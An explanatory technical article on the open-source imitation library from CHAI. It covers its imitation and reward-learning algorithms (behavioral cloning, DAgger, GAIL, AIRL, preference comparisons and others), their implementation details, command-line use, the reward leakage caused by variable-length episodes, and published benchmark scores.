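# The imitation library: open-source imitation and reward-learning algorithms

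## What the library does and which algorithm fits which data

The imitation library is an open-source Python package for training agents from examples of good behaviour, or from people's judgements about behaviour, instead of a hand-written reward. It began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. It runs on PyTorch and Stable-Baselines3 (SB3), a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

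An agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a real robot's surroundings. At each step it receives a state and picks an action using its policy, a rule that turns states into actions and is usually a neural network. A reward function scores each step. The return is the sum of those scores over an episode (one run from start to finish) or a fragment of one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the return.

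All of this assumes that someone can write down the reward function. That is easy for chess, where a win can earn one point, but hard for driving. If a programmer rewards progress along the road and penalises collisions, the policy may learn to tailgate and brake hard, because the reward function doesn't penalise either. Each fix adds another term whose weight someone has to guess. Yet many people can drive, and most passengers can tell which of two short rides was better. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, argue that the difficulty of reward engineering worsens the instability and slow convergence of reinforcement learning, and that learning from an expert avoids this difficulty.

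A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert. The expert can be a human or another controller, according to Stable-Baselines' *Pre-Training (Behavior Cloning)* page. Researchers often use a policy they have already trained on a known reward, because that makes the imitator easy to check. Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. Reward learning first infers a reward function, from demonstrations or from preferences between pieces of behaviour, and then trains a policy on it. Reward learning from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines as inferring a reward function that explains what the expert did. Learning a reward makes sense for someone who wants to inspect it or train a new policy on it later.

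### Origin and purpose

The repository dates from 8 December 2018, according to the package index ecosyste.ms, and CHAI (2019) announced the library the following July. Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer had collected the algorithms that CHAI researchers commonly used. The early versions ran on TensorFlow. Version 0.1.0, from May 2020, contained prototypes of four algorithms, and version 0.2.0, from March 2021, was the first to use PyTorch and SB3. In *imitation* (2022), Gleave, Taufeeque and eight colleagues from UC Berkeley, FAR AI (a non-profit that does AI safety research) and ETH Zurich present seven algorithms and report that automated tests cover 98% of the code. Version 1.0.0, the first stable release, added a beta version of an eighth algorithm, SQIL (imitation's *Release Notes*, 2023).

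The developers wanted to provide trustworthy baselines and a base for new algorithms. They write in the imitation documentation that small implementation details can greatly change an imitation algorithm's performance, so a researcher who compares a new method with a poor implementation of an old one may find an improvement that isn't there. For people building new algorithms, the policy network, reward network, optimiser and reinforcement-learning algorithm can each be swapped without editing the library.

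The SB3 documentation refers users who want to train agents with demonstrations to the imitation library. The older Stable-Baselines included GAIL, an imitation algorithm, and a `pretrain()` method for cloning an expert, but SB3's developers removed both. Stable-Baselines3's *Migrating from Stable-Baselines* gives the reason for dropping GAIL as "we are focusing on model-free RL only". This is a little odd, since GAIL normally has a model-free algorithm inside it. The launch post for Stable-Baselines3 explains the decision more clearly. The developers wanted a small core that they could maintain, and chose to rely on outside projects for imitation learning.

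### Choosing an algorithm

The project's README, published by HumanCompatibleAI (CHAI's GitHub account), lists eight algorithms, including the three summarized here. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and rewards the learner for steps that the discriminator labels as the expert's. Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL) also trains a discriminator this way but builds it around a reward network, so training also produces a reusable reward function. The preference comparisons algorithm, which the README lists as Deep RL from Human Preferences, fits a reward network to judgements about which of two fragments of behaviour is better and trains a policy on the learned reward.

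| Algorithm | Data it needs | Environment to act in? | Yields a reward function? | Continuous actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Demonstrations | No | No | Yes |
| DAgger | An expert who answers during training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Density-based reward | Demonstrations | Only to train the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Demonstrations, or the expert's state-visit frequencies | No, but it needs a complete model of one | Yes | No |
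| GAIL | Demonstrations | Yes | No, only a training signal | Yes |
| AIRL | Demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference comparisons | Judgements between pairs of fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SQIL | Demonstrations | Yes | No | Not with its default algorithm |

Behavioral cloning is the only practical option for someone who has recorded demonstrations but no simulator. The density method can fit a reward to the same recordings, but training a policy on that reward requires an environment. If the expert is willing to supply actions during training, DAgger is probably the better choice, because it addresses cloning's main weakness, which is that small errors can lead the policy into states the demonstrations don't cover.

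With demonstrations and a simulator but no expert to query, the candidates are GAIL, AIRL, SQIL and the density method, and the amount of simulator time each needs starts to matter. Sen and Bhatnagar attribute GAIL's "severe sample inefficiency" to the on-policy algorithms it uses, such as TRPO, which learn only from steps the current policy has just taken and then discard them. SQIL stores old steps and reuses them, so it should need fewer, but this is an inference from its design that would still need to be tested on the task at hand.

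Preference comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate. For example, a person can't control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Maximum causal entropy IRL suits small problems whose rules the user knows completely.

### Behavioral cloning and how its errors compound

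Behavioral cloning is ordinary supervised learning. The demonstrations become a pile of pairs, each a state and the action that the expert took there, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. With $N$ pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, the library by default minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \;-\; 0.001\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

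where $H$ is the policy's average entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The second term is a mild push against overconfidence. The user can also add a penalty on large network weights, which is off by default. The trainer asks for a description of the possible states and actions and never for an environment, which is why it works from a log alone.

According to imitation's *Behavioral Cloning (BC)* page, a cloned policy often generalises poorly and doesn't recover well from errors, because its training data comes only from states the expert visited. A driver who never leaves the lane supplies no examples of steering back into it. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of straying from the expert's path at each step and, pessimistically, never finds its way back. It then spends an average of about 37 steps off the path in a 100-step episode and about 114 in a 200-step episode,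 roughly three times as many. A policy that recovered at once would average one step off the path in the shorter episode and two in the longer one.

A low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a cloned policy will behave well. Cloning works best with short episodes, or with demonstrations varied enough to include some recoveries from mistakes.

### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this gap by collecting expert actions in the states that the learner reaches. In each training round, the agent runs in the environment, and at every step the expert names the action it would take. The library executes the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's own action otherwise, but it always saves the expert's action. After each round, it runs behavioral cloning on all the data collected so far, for four passes by default.

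The fraction $\beta$ starts at 1, so round 0 is plain behavioral cloning, and then it falls. Under the linear schedule in the imitation source code,

$$\beta_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{R-k}{R}\right)$$

where $k$ is the round number, counted from 0, and $R$ is the number of rounds over which $\beta$ declines. With $R = 5$ the values are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0, at which point the learner does all the driving and the expert only comments. There is also an exponential schedule, which multiplies $\beta$ by a fixed factor each round.

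The default is $R = 15$. With the simpler of the library's two DAgger trainers, every round lasts at least 500 environment steps and at least three episodes, so a run of 2,000 steps completes at most four rounds and $\beta$ never drops below 0.8. The expert is still choosing at least four in five actions when training stops, and the learner has seen few of the states that its own mistakes lead to. Reaching $\beta = 0$ takes at least 7,500 steps, so a faster schedule seems sensible for a short run. The average episode reward that the trainer logs also comes from this mixture of expert and learner, so in early rounds it mostly measures the expert.

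The main drawback of DAgger is the time it takes from the expert, who must give 500 answers in a round of 500 steps. A trained policy can act as the expert and give those answers without human effort, which is how the simpler trainer, `SimpleDAggerTrainer`, works. For feedback from a person, the imitation documentation recommends the lower-level `DAggerTrainer`.

### Rewards from density

The density method turns demonstrations into a reward function in the most direct way imaginable: a step scores high if it resembles steps in the demonstrations. The library places a small bump of probability, by default a Gaussian, on every demonstrated state-action pair, adds the bumps up into a smooth density $\hat p$, and uses

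$$r(s,a) = \log \hat p(s,a)$$

as the reward. An SB3 algorithm then trains a policy on it. The width of the bumps is the setting that matters most. If they are too narrow, everything except an exact copy of the expert scores terribly, and if they are too wide, everything scores about the same. The developers suggest a width between 0.1 and 1 once the inputs have been rescaled to unit variance, which the library does by default.

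A user can also model the density of states alone, or of pairs of successive states. With states alone, an agent can collect a good return by staying in the few states that the expert visited most. Fitting a separate density for each time step addresses this, because the agent then has to be in states that the expert tended to visit at that step.

The imitation library's *Density-Based Reward Modeling* page lists three weaknesses of the method: it performs poorly with high-dimensional states and actions, its reward isn't interpretable, and it depends on representative demonstrations. The first looks like the most serious. When the states are camera images, almost no new frame lies close to a demonstrated one, so the density gives the learner little information. In low dimensions the method is a reasonable baseline, but it isn't quick to train. For the page's simulated pendulum example, the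 developers advise a million steps of policy training to approach the expert's performance.

### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL) narrows the choice by assuming that the expert usually, but not always, picks the better action. Among all policies that visit states as often as the expert does, it selects the most random one and looks for a reward function that would produce that policy. Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL when they wrote.

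The imitation implementation is tabular: it needs a finite list of states and actions, a fixed episode length, and the exact probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of every transition. Each iteration begins with a reward network that assigns a score $r(s)$ to every state. The code then works backwards from the last step $t$ of the episode to the first:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

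$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V_t(s)$ is the value of the state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (the default of 1 leaves them undiscounted). At the last step, $Q$ is just the reward. The policy picks each action with probability $e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$. With two actions of values 1 and 0, it takes the better one about 73% of the time.

Next, the code computes how often this policy would visit each state and compares that with the expert's frequencies. The update pushes the reward up in states the expert visits more often than the policy does, and down in states the policy visits more often. The loop ends when the two frequencies differ by no more than 0.001 in every state, when the gradient is close to zero, or after 1,000 iterations.

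No agent acts during this process, because the transition table already contains everything an agent could learn by acting. Needing that table also limits the method to toy problems. The example on imitation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* page uses a grid of 4 by 7 cells with episodes of eight steps. Such a grid is useful for testing because its true reward is available, so a researcher can compare the learned reward with it cell by cell.

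### SQIL

Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL) uses fixed rewards instead of learning a reward function or training a discriminator. It assigns a reward of 1 to each expert step and 0 to each of the learner's steps, overwriting whatever reward the environment returned. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner's stored experience.

This works even though the learner gets a reward of 0 when it does exactly what the expert did. The same step then appears in both halves of the data, with a reward of 1 in one half and 0 in the other, so its average reward is higher than that of actions the expert never took. The algorithm also values an action by what follows it, so a step that leads from a state outside the demonstrations back to one in them gets a positive value, although its own reward is 0. Behavioral cloning gives the learner no such incentive to return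 to the expert's path.

The imitation documentation and source code differ on which SB3 algorithms SQIL can use. According to a note in the documentation, the implementation uses SB3's DQN, a Q-learning algorithm for discrete actions, and so supports only discrete actions. The note adds that the word "soft" could mislead, because SB3's DQN doesn't implement soft Q-learning. The README table also lists support for discrete actions only. In the source code, however, DQN is only the default. The `rl_algo_class` parameter accepts any of SB3's off-policy algorithms (those that can learn from stored steps), and a code comment names SAC and TD3, both of which handle continuous actions. The release notes for version 1.0.0 also list this option, so the documentation note seems to predate the change. A user with continuous actions can try SQIL with SAC, but should treat it as less proven than the default.

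Even the default algorithm needs many training steps. The example in the documentation trains for 1,000 steps on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, but a comment in the code recommends 1,000,000 to match the expert.

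## How the code trains a policy or a reward

The eight algorithms need different data but share an interface. According to imitation's *Developer Guide*, every algorithm has a `train` method and inherits from one base class, `BaseImitationAlgorithm`. Algorithms that learn from demonstrations also share a way of loading them and a `policy` property that returns the trained policy. A researcher who moves from behavioral cloning to GAIL can therefore keep the code that loads demonstrations and tests the trained policy.

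These classes don't implement reinforcement learning themselves. The user creates an SB3 algorithm, such as the on-policy method Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and passes it to GAIL as an argument. In the older Stable-Baselines, GAIL was a subclass of TRPO (Stable Baselines, *Source code for stable_baselines.gail.model*), so users had to rewrite the class to run GAIL with any other algorithm. AIRL rejects some SB3 algorithms, so Gleave and colleagues slightly overstate the choice when they write that users can configure their algorithms with any of SB3's seven or with a custom one that has the same interface.

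Each logical step of an algorithm has its own method, so a developer can build a new algorithm by subclassing an old one and replacing only the steps that differ. GAIL and AIRL both subclass `AdversarialTrainer`, which contains the training loop, the storage of environment steps and the logging. Each subclass adds little more than a formula for the discriminator's output, a reward for training the policy and a reward to keep after training.

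### One round of adversarial training

In each round, imitation's `AdversarialTrainer` first trains the policy by running the SB3 algorithm for a set number of steps, with the learned reward in place of the environment's. With PPO, the default is one full batch of experience, which is 2,048 steps from each parallel copy of the environment unless the user changes that number. The trainer then stores these steps in a buffer. By default the buffer holds only one round's steps, so the discriminator always trains on the policy's latest behaviour.

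Each round ends with discriminator updates, two by default. Each update takes a batch of expert steps and an equal number of learner steps from the buffer, and adjusts the network to classify them better. The policy trains on the new reward in the next round. Because the policy trains before the discriminator, its first update uses a randomly initialised reward network.

The trainer stops when another round would exceed the requested number of steps, so a short run can train for fewer steps than requested. The example on imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* page uses eight parallel environments, so each round takes 16,384 steps. With the total set to 20,000 steps, the example completes only one round. The recommended total for matching the expert, given in a code comment, is 2,000,000 steps, or 122 rounds.

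If a run fails, a good first check is the `debug_use_ground_truth` option, which trains the policy on the environment's own reward. If the policy still doesn't improve, the problem is in the reinforcement-learning settings, and changing the discriminator won't fix it.

### GAIL's reward

In GAIL, the reward network takes a step and outputs a number $L$, the log-odds that the step came from the expert. The imitation source code converts it into a probability $D$ and then into a reward $R$:

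$$D = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}, \qquad R = -\log(1-D)$$

| $L$ | $D$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

These labels are the reverse of those in the original GAIL paper, where $D=1$ means that the step came from the learner. The library's developers changed the formula to match their labels, so the two versions agree.

The reward is positive even for a step that looks nothing like the expert's, so an agent can increase its return simply by prolonging an episode. This is one reason the trainer raises an error by default when episodes differ in length.

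GAIL's reward is also poorly suited to reuse. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the imitator is perfect, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then 0.69 everywhere, so a new policy trained on it would learn nothing.

### AIRL's reward

AIRL avoids this by including the learner's own policy in the discriminator. With $r(s,a)$ as the output of the reward network and $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the imitation source code computes

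$$\operatorname{logit} D = r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where the logit is the log-odds, the same quantity as GAIL's $L$. Suppose that $r = -1$ for some action. If the learner takes that action 10% of the time, the logit is $-1 + 2.30 = 1.30$ and $D$ is 0.79. If the learner takes it 90% of the time, the logit is $-0.89$ and $D$ is 0.29. The learned reward is the same in both cases, but an action that the learner rarely takes is more likely to have come from the expert.

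When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The reward network still ranks actions by how often the expert takes them.

AIRL also needs a stochastic policy because the formula uses $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for the expert's actions too. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions instead of always choosing the same one. A deterministic policy gives probability zero to every action but its own choice, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. AIRL's constructor therefore raises a `TypeError` unless the learner uses SAC's policy or one of SB3's actor-critic policies, such as PPO's. DQN and TD3 fail this check.

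According to the AIRL documentation page, the expert's choices must be somewhat random. The theory also assumes this, but the code never checks it, so demonstrations from a deterministic expert won't raise an error.

### Where the code departs from the AIRL paper

Fu and colleagues train the policy on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The library trains the policy on the reward network's output, without the $-\log \pi$ term.

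That term rewards randomness. The average of $-\log \pi$ over a policy's actions is its entropy $H$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

Dropping the term is harmless if the reinforcement-learning algorithm adds an equivalent entropy bonus. SAC maximises reward plus entropy, so it should optimise the paper's objective when its entropy coefficient is fixed at 1. PPO can include the policy's entropy at the current state in its loss, but it doesn't count future entropy in the return, so it only approximates that objective. The documented AIRL example uses PPO with `ent_coef=0.0`, which turns off the entropy bonus.

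If an expert picks between two actions 73% and 27% of the time, and the learner already matches it, the reward network gives the actions $\log 0.73 = -0.31$ and $\log 0.27 = -1.31$. Subtracting $\log \pi$, as in the paper, leaves 0 for both, so the reward favours neither action. With the library's reward, the first action scores 1 point more, and PPO shifts towards taking it every time. That action then becomes more common among the learner's steps than the expert's, so the discriminator lowers its reward in the next round. This probably matters little when the expert is nearly deterministic, but SAC looks like the safer choice when the expert is more random.

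The library also updates the policy and the discriminator in a different order. In the paper, each iteration collects the learner's steps, trains the discriminator on them and then updates the policy. The library updates the policy first, using the reward from the previous round. *Adversarial algorithm matching original paper's implementation* (taufeeque9, 2023), a draft change by one of the library's developers, restores the paper's order. The change is awkward to implement because SB3's on-policy algorithms calculate how good each action was as soon as they collect the steps, and a new reward makes those calculations out of date. The draft hasn't entered the main code, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / HumanCompatibleAI/imitation issues and pull requests* lists it as open. A lag of one round seems less serious than the missing entropy term, since later rounds can make up for it.

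### Which part of an AIRL reward to keep

In the version of AIRL that aims at reusable rewards, the network's output has two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward itself, $s'$ is the next state, and $h$ is a second network that assigns each state a potential. The terms in $h$ are called shaping. They can speed up learning by rewarding the agent for moving towards promising states, and they never change which policy is best in the training environment, because whatever the agent gains by entering a state it loses on leaving.

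A shaped reward that depends on the training environment's dynamics may favour the wrong policy if those dynamics change. The library therefore keeps the base reward $g$ and discards the shaping term $h$. AIRL's `reward_test` property does this by removing every wrapper (a layer of code that modifies the network's output) from the base network. This also removes any normalisation, so the saved reward may have a different scale from the one used in training.

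Removing the shaping isn't enough to guarantee that the reward transfers. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the dynamics meet a further technical condition, AIRL at its optimum recovers the true reward up to a constant. By default, the library's `BasicShapedRewardNet` feeds both state and action to $g$. Setting `use_action=False` removes the action so that the reward can meet the state-only requirement for transfer, but the documented example doesn't do this.

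The example's discount factors $\gamma$ are also mismatched. PPO uses 0.95, but the reward network uses its default of 0.99 for shaping, which is neutral only if the two are equal.

### Preference comparisons

Preference comparisons use a separate loop. In each pass, the library runs the current agent, cuts the recorded episodes into 100-step fragments, and pairs the fragments at random. It then collects a preference for each pair, refits the reward network to the preferences gathered so far, and trains the policy on the updated reward.

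To fit the network, the code needs a rule that connects rewards to preferences. It adds up the predicted rewards in each fragment to get returns $R_A$ and $R_B$, and assumes that the probability of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_B - R_A}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model named on imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page. If A's return is higher by 2, the probability that the judge prefers A is about 0.88. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual answer. It is 0.13 if the judge preferred A and 2.13 if the judge preferred B, so an unlikely answer changes the network much more.

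One answer covers 100 steps and doesn't show which of them were good, so the network can only learn this from many comparisons. It also can't learn an absolute level of reward, because adding 5 to every step raises both returns equally and leaves the probability unchanged.

In the first pass, before any policy training, the code collects 10% of the comparisons and fits the reward network for 200 times the usual number of epochs (full runs through the data). This gives the agent a somewhat sensible reward to start from. The code then allocates more of the remaining comparisons to the earlier passes. In the documented example, which uses 200 comparisons and five iterations, the first pass gets 20 comparisons and the five after it get 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25.

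The agent therefore trains in six passes, although the code divides `total_timesteps` by five. The fragments cause a larger discrepancy. Each comparison needs 200 steps of behaviour, so 200 comparisons need 40,000, but the example sets `total_timesteps` to 5,000. The code reuses steps from policy training where it can and runs the agent longer to get the rest. Comparing the method's use of simulator time with GAIL's therefore requires counting the environment steps directly.

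### Where the preferences come from

The built-in source of preferences, `SyntheticGatherer`, generates them without human input. It computes each fragment's return under the environment's true reward and samples a preference from the same formula. This is useful for testing, but it requires the reward function that the method is supposed to replace.

This limit still applied in June 2026, when imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page described synthetic preferences as "currently the only option". Version 1.0.0 added interactive policies that gather data from a user, according to the release notes, but these collect actions, as DAgger requires, rather than comparisons between fragments.

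A user who wants human judgements has to write a subclass of `PreferenceGatherer`, as Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, did for its own workers. The subclass needs one method, which takes a list of fragment pairs and returns 1 where the person prefers the first fragment, 0 where they prefer the second and 0.5 for a tie. The answers must be an array of 32-bit floats, or the code raises an error. Most of the work is in producing something for people to watch, because the fragments contain states and actions but not necessarily pictures.

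Synthetic preferences are probably easier to learn from than human ones. According to an open issue in the Ecosyste.ms list, the synthetic answers are often nearly deterministic. Returns over 100 steps can easily differ by 10, and under the formula, the worse fragment then wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. People make mistakes far more often. Raising the gatherer's `temperature` setting, which divides the returns before the comparison, adds errors and makes the test more realistic.

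### Reward networks and their wrappers

GAIL, AIRL and preference comparisons all use the same kind of reward network. Its `forward` method returns rewards that PyTorch can differentiate, which is necessary for fitting the network. Its `predict_processed` method applies any extra processing and returns plain numbers for training a policy. According to imitation's *Reward Networks* page, this processing helps train the policy but doesn't help fit the network.

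Wrappers follow the same division. A `ForwardWrapper`, such as AIRL's shaping, changes both modes. A `PredictProcessedWrapper` changes only what the policy receives. The most common of these is `NormalizedRewardNet`, which subtracts the running mean of the rewards and divides by their running standard deviation. Without it, the reward's scale can drift as the network trains, and the policy has to adapt to that drift while learning the task. SB3's `VecNormalize` divides rewards by a running estimate based on the return and doesn't centre them.

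The normalisation wrapper updates its statistics every time it computes a reward for the policy, so a user evaluating a finished network should switch this off with `update_stats=False`. With GAIL, the wrapper appears to have no effect on the policy's reward, because GAIL's conversion from $L$ to $R$ calls the network's `forward` method, which bypasses the normalisation.

For preference comparisons, the library can also train an ensemble of several reward networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, so their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. The code can generate more fragment pairs than it needs and select only those on which the predictions differ most for comparison. This could save a good deal of time when a person is making the comparisons.

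Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also change the reward. `AddSTDRewardWrapper` adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' rewards to their mean. A negative multiple makes the agent avoid steps with uncertain rewards, and a positive one encourages it to explore them. The multiple is zero by default, which leaves the reward as the mean.

### A run from the command line

None of this requires writing Python. The library includes scripts that users configure through Sacred, a tool for setting up and recording experiments. The following two commands, adapted from the imitation README, train an expert to swing up a pendulum and then train a GAIL policy on its demonstrations:

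```
python -m imitation.scripts.train_rl with pendulum \
    logging.log_dir=quickstart/rl/

python -m imitation.scripts.train_adversarial gail with pendulum \
    demonstrations.source=local \
    demonstrations.path=quickstart/rl/rollouts/final.npz
```

The first command trains PPO on the pendulum's true reward and saves the expert's episodes in `final.npz`. The second loads that file and runs the adversarial loop. Replacing `gail` with `airl` switches the algorithm. The README's versions of these commands include several options named `fast`, which shorten the runs. These options are useful for checking an installation, but a policy trained with them has barely started to learn.

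Everything after `with` is configuration. The word `pendulum` selects a named group of settings, and each `key=value` pair overrides one setting. Sacred divides the settings into "ingredients", such as the environment, the demonstrations, the reward network and the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is why some settings have prefixes like `demonstrations.`. Adding `print_config` after a script's name lists the options. For GAIL and AIRL, that list omits the settings specific to the chosen algorithm, but `show_config=True` prints the complete set at the start of a run.

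When run from the command line, GAIL with SAC seems to train on $L$ instead of $R$. The steps stored by an off-policy algorithm such as SAC carry rewards from an earlier version of the reward network, so the script supplies a function that recalculates them. In the imitation source code, this function uses the network's direct output, which is correct for AIRL, but for GAIL that output is $L$. Unlike the reward in GAIL's own code, $L$ can be negative.

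When a run ends, the script saves the policy in `checkpoints/final/gen_policy/`, next to two reward files, `reward_train.pt` and `reward_test.pt`. Both files contain the same reward for GAIL, but for AIRL the test file contains the stripped version. The script also returns statistics for the imitator and the expert. The imitator's ordinary return uses the learned reward, so it isn't comparable with the expert's. The imitator's return under the true reward is in `monitor_return`.

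## How to evaluate a run, and what the published benchmarks show

The true return in `monitor_return` measures how well a policy performs its task, not how much it learned from the demonstrations. In many standard tasks, an agent can do fairly well after learning almost nothing from them, because the way episodes end reveals information about the reward.

### Episodes that end early

An environment has a variable horizon if its episodes can end early, on success or failure. A CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, and a MountainCar episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill. Ending early speeds up ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent takes fewer steps in situations whose outcome is already settled. But the rule for ending an episode depends on what counts as success or failure, so it contains information about the reward.

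Good results on CartPole or MountainCar predict very little about how an algorithm will do on tasks whose episodes don't end based on success or failure. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a constant reward of +1 per step is enough to make the agent keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top, so a constant reward of −1 per step makes the agent get there as soon as possible. According to imitation's documentation, an algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

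GAIL doesn't even have to learn the sign of its reward, which is always positive. When the discriminator can't tell the learner from the expert, the reward is 0.69 a step, so an episode of 1,000 steps earns 690 and an episode of 100 steps earns 69. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this bias toward longer episodes in isolation on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. The discriminator was untrained and output 0.5 for every step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioral cloning.

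The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while a learner takes four because it steps back from the middle to the start once. After the discriminator has trained on this learner, GAIL's reward is 0.69 for moving from the start to the middle, 1.10 for moving to the goal, and close to 0 for stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's route earns 1.78, so reinforcement learning favours the detour. In their tests with a simulated robot arm, an agent trained with this reward failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

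AIRL's original reward can take either sign, but it is also biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps and gives them mostly negative rewards, so the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both biases by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends. The developers of imitation point out that this only lets every algorithm exploit the ending equally well and doesn't stop the leak.

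By default, GAIL, AIRL and preference comparisons raise an error if episodes vary in length. Behavioral cloning and DAgger skip this check because they fit single steps and never use a return, so they can't exploit information leaked by episode length. The documentation doesn't list SQIL among the algorithms with the check, but its rewards are 0 or 1, never negative, so it should also favour long episodes. It makes sense to test SQIL on fixed-length tasks as well.

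A user can override the error with `allow_variable_horizon=True`, but the developers don't officially support such runs. They accept the override for unit tests and for studying the bias itself. They also accept it when the ending rule is trivial compared with the task, such as ending a Rubik's cube episode if the robot falls over. In that case, they want researchers to disclose the leak. A researcher could also train the same agent on a constant reward and report its score next to the imitator's to show how much of the performance came from the ending rule.

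### Fixed-length tasks

Fixed-length episodes remove this problem. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a constant reward of 0.69 gives every policy a total of 690, so the agent learns nothing from it. CHAI's companion package of environments, seals (2020), includes fixed-length versions of common tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The standard HalfCheetah and Swimmer tasks never end early, but Ant, Hopper and Walker can, so seals disables early endings for those three.

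The package removes other leaks too, such as a game score visible on the screen. It also makes each observation include whatever the true reward depends on. For the MuJoCo robots, this includes their position, because a reward network can't learn to reward forward movement without it. Besides these adapted environments, seals has small diagnostic tasks that each test one aspect of an algorithm.

### The 2022 benchmark

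Gleave and colleagues tested GAIL, AIRL, behavioral cloning and DAgger on the five seals tasks named above, in which simulated robots learn to move forward. They trained each algorithm on each task with five random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) and recorded about 50 episodes from each run.

Returns on different tasks aren't comparable, so the developers also rescale them to make a random policy score 0 and the expert score 1. On Ant, AIRL's average return was −110, against −356 for a random policy and 2,408 for the expert. Its normalised score is therefore

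$$\frac{-110-(-356)}{2408-(-356)} = \frac{246}{2764} = 0.09$$

which is barely better than acting at random. The table sets the 2022 scores, calculated in this way from the published returns, beside those in imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which covers version 1.0 of the library.

| Task | GAIL, 2022 → 1.0 | AIRL, 2022 → 1.0 | Behavioral cloning, 2022 → 1.0 | DAgger, 2022 → 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
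| Ant | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.09 → 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.88 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 1.19 → 1.02 |
| Hopper | 1.01 → 0.94 | 1.02 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 1.01 |
| Swimmer | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.99 |
| Walker | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.28 → 0.46 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Most of the 2022 scores are close to 1, but AIRL also failed on Walker and DAgger failed on Hopper. Gleave and colleagues note that the original papers did not test AIRL on Walker or DAgger on Hopper, so the algorithms may not work well there. The original AIRL paper did report success on Ant, but with a custom version of the robot.

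The explanation for DAgger isn't very convincing. DAgger starts with behavioral cloning and then adds data, so it shouldn't do far worse than cloning, which scored 0.86 on the same task. A bad setting or a bug seems more likely.

The 2022 results are also less precise than the paper's intervals suggest. The paper gives AIRL's return on HalfCheetah as 3,444 ± 189, where ± 189 is meant to be a 95% confidence interval. The five seeds returned 1,674, 3,492, 3,652, 3,960 and 4,441, according to the run files in *Document running the entire benchmarking suite*, a proposed addition to the imitation repository. An ordinary 95% interval for those five numbers is about ± 1,300. On Ant, the same calculation gives about ± 275, compared with the paper's ± 37. The returns of the individual seeds are therefore a better basis for comparing a new method with these results.

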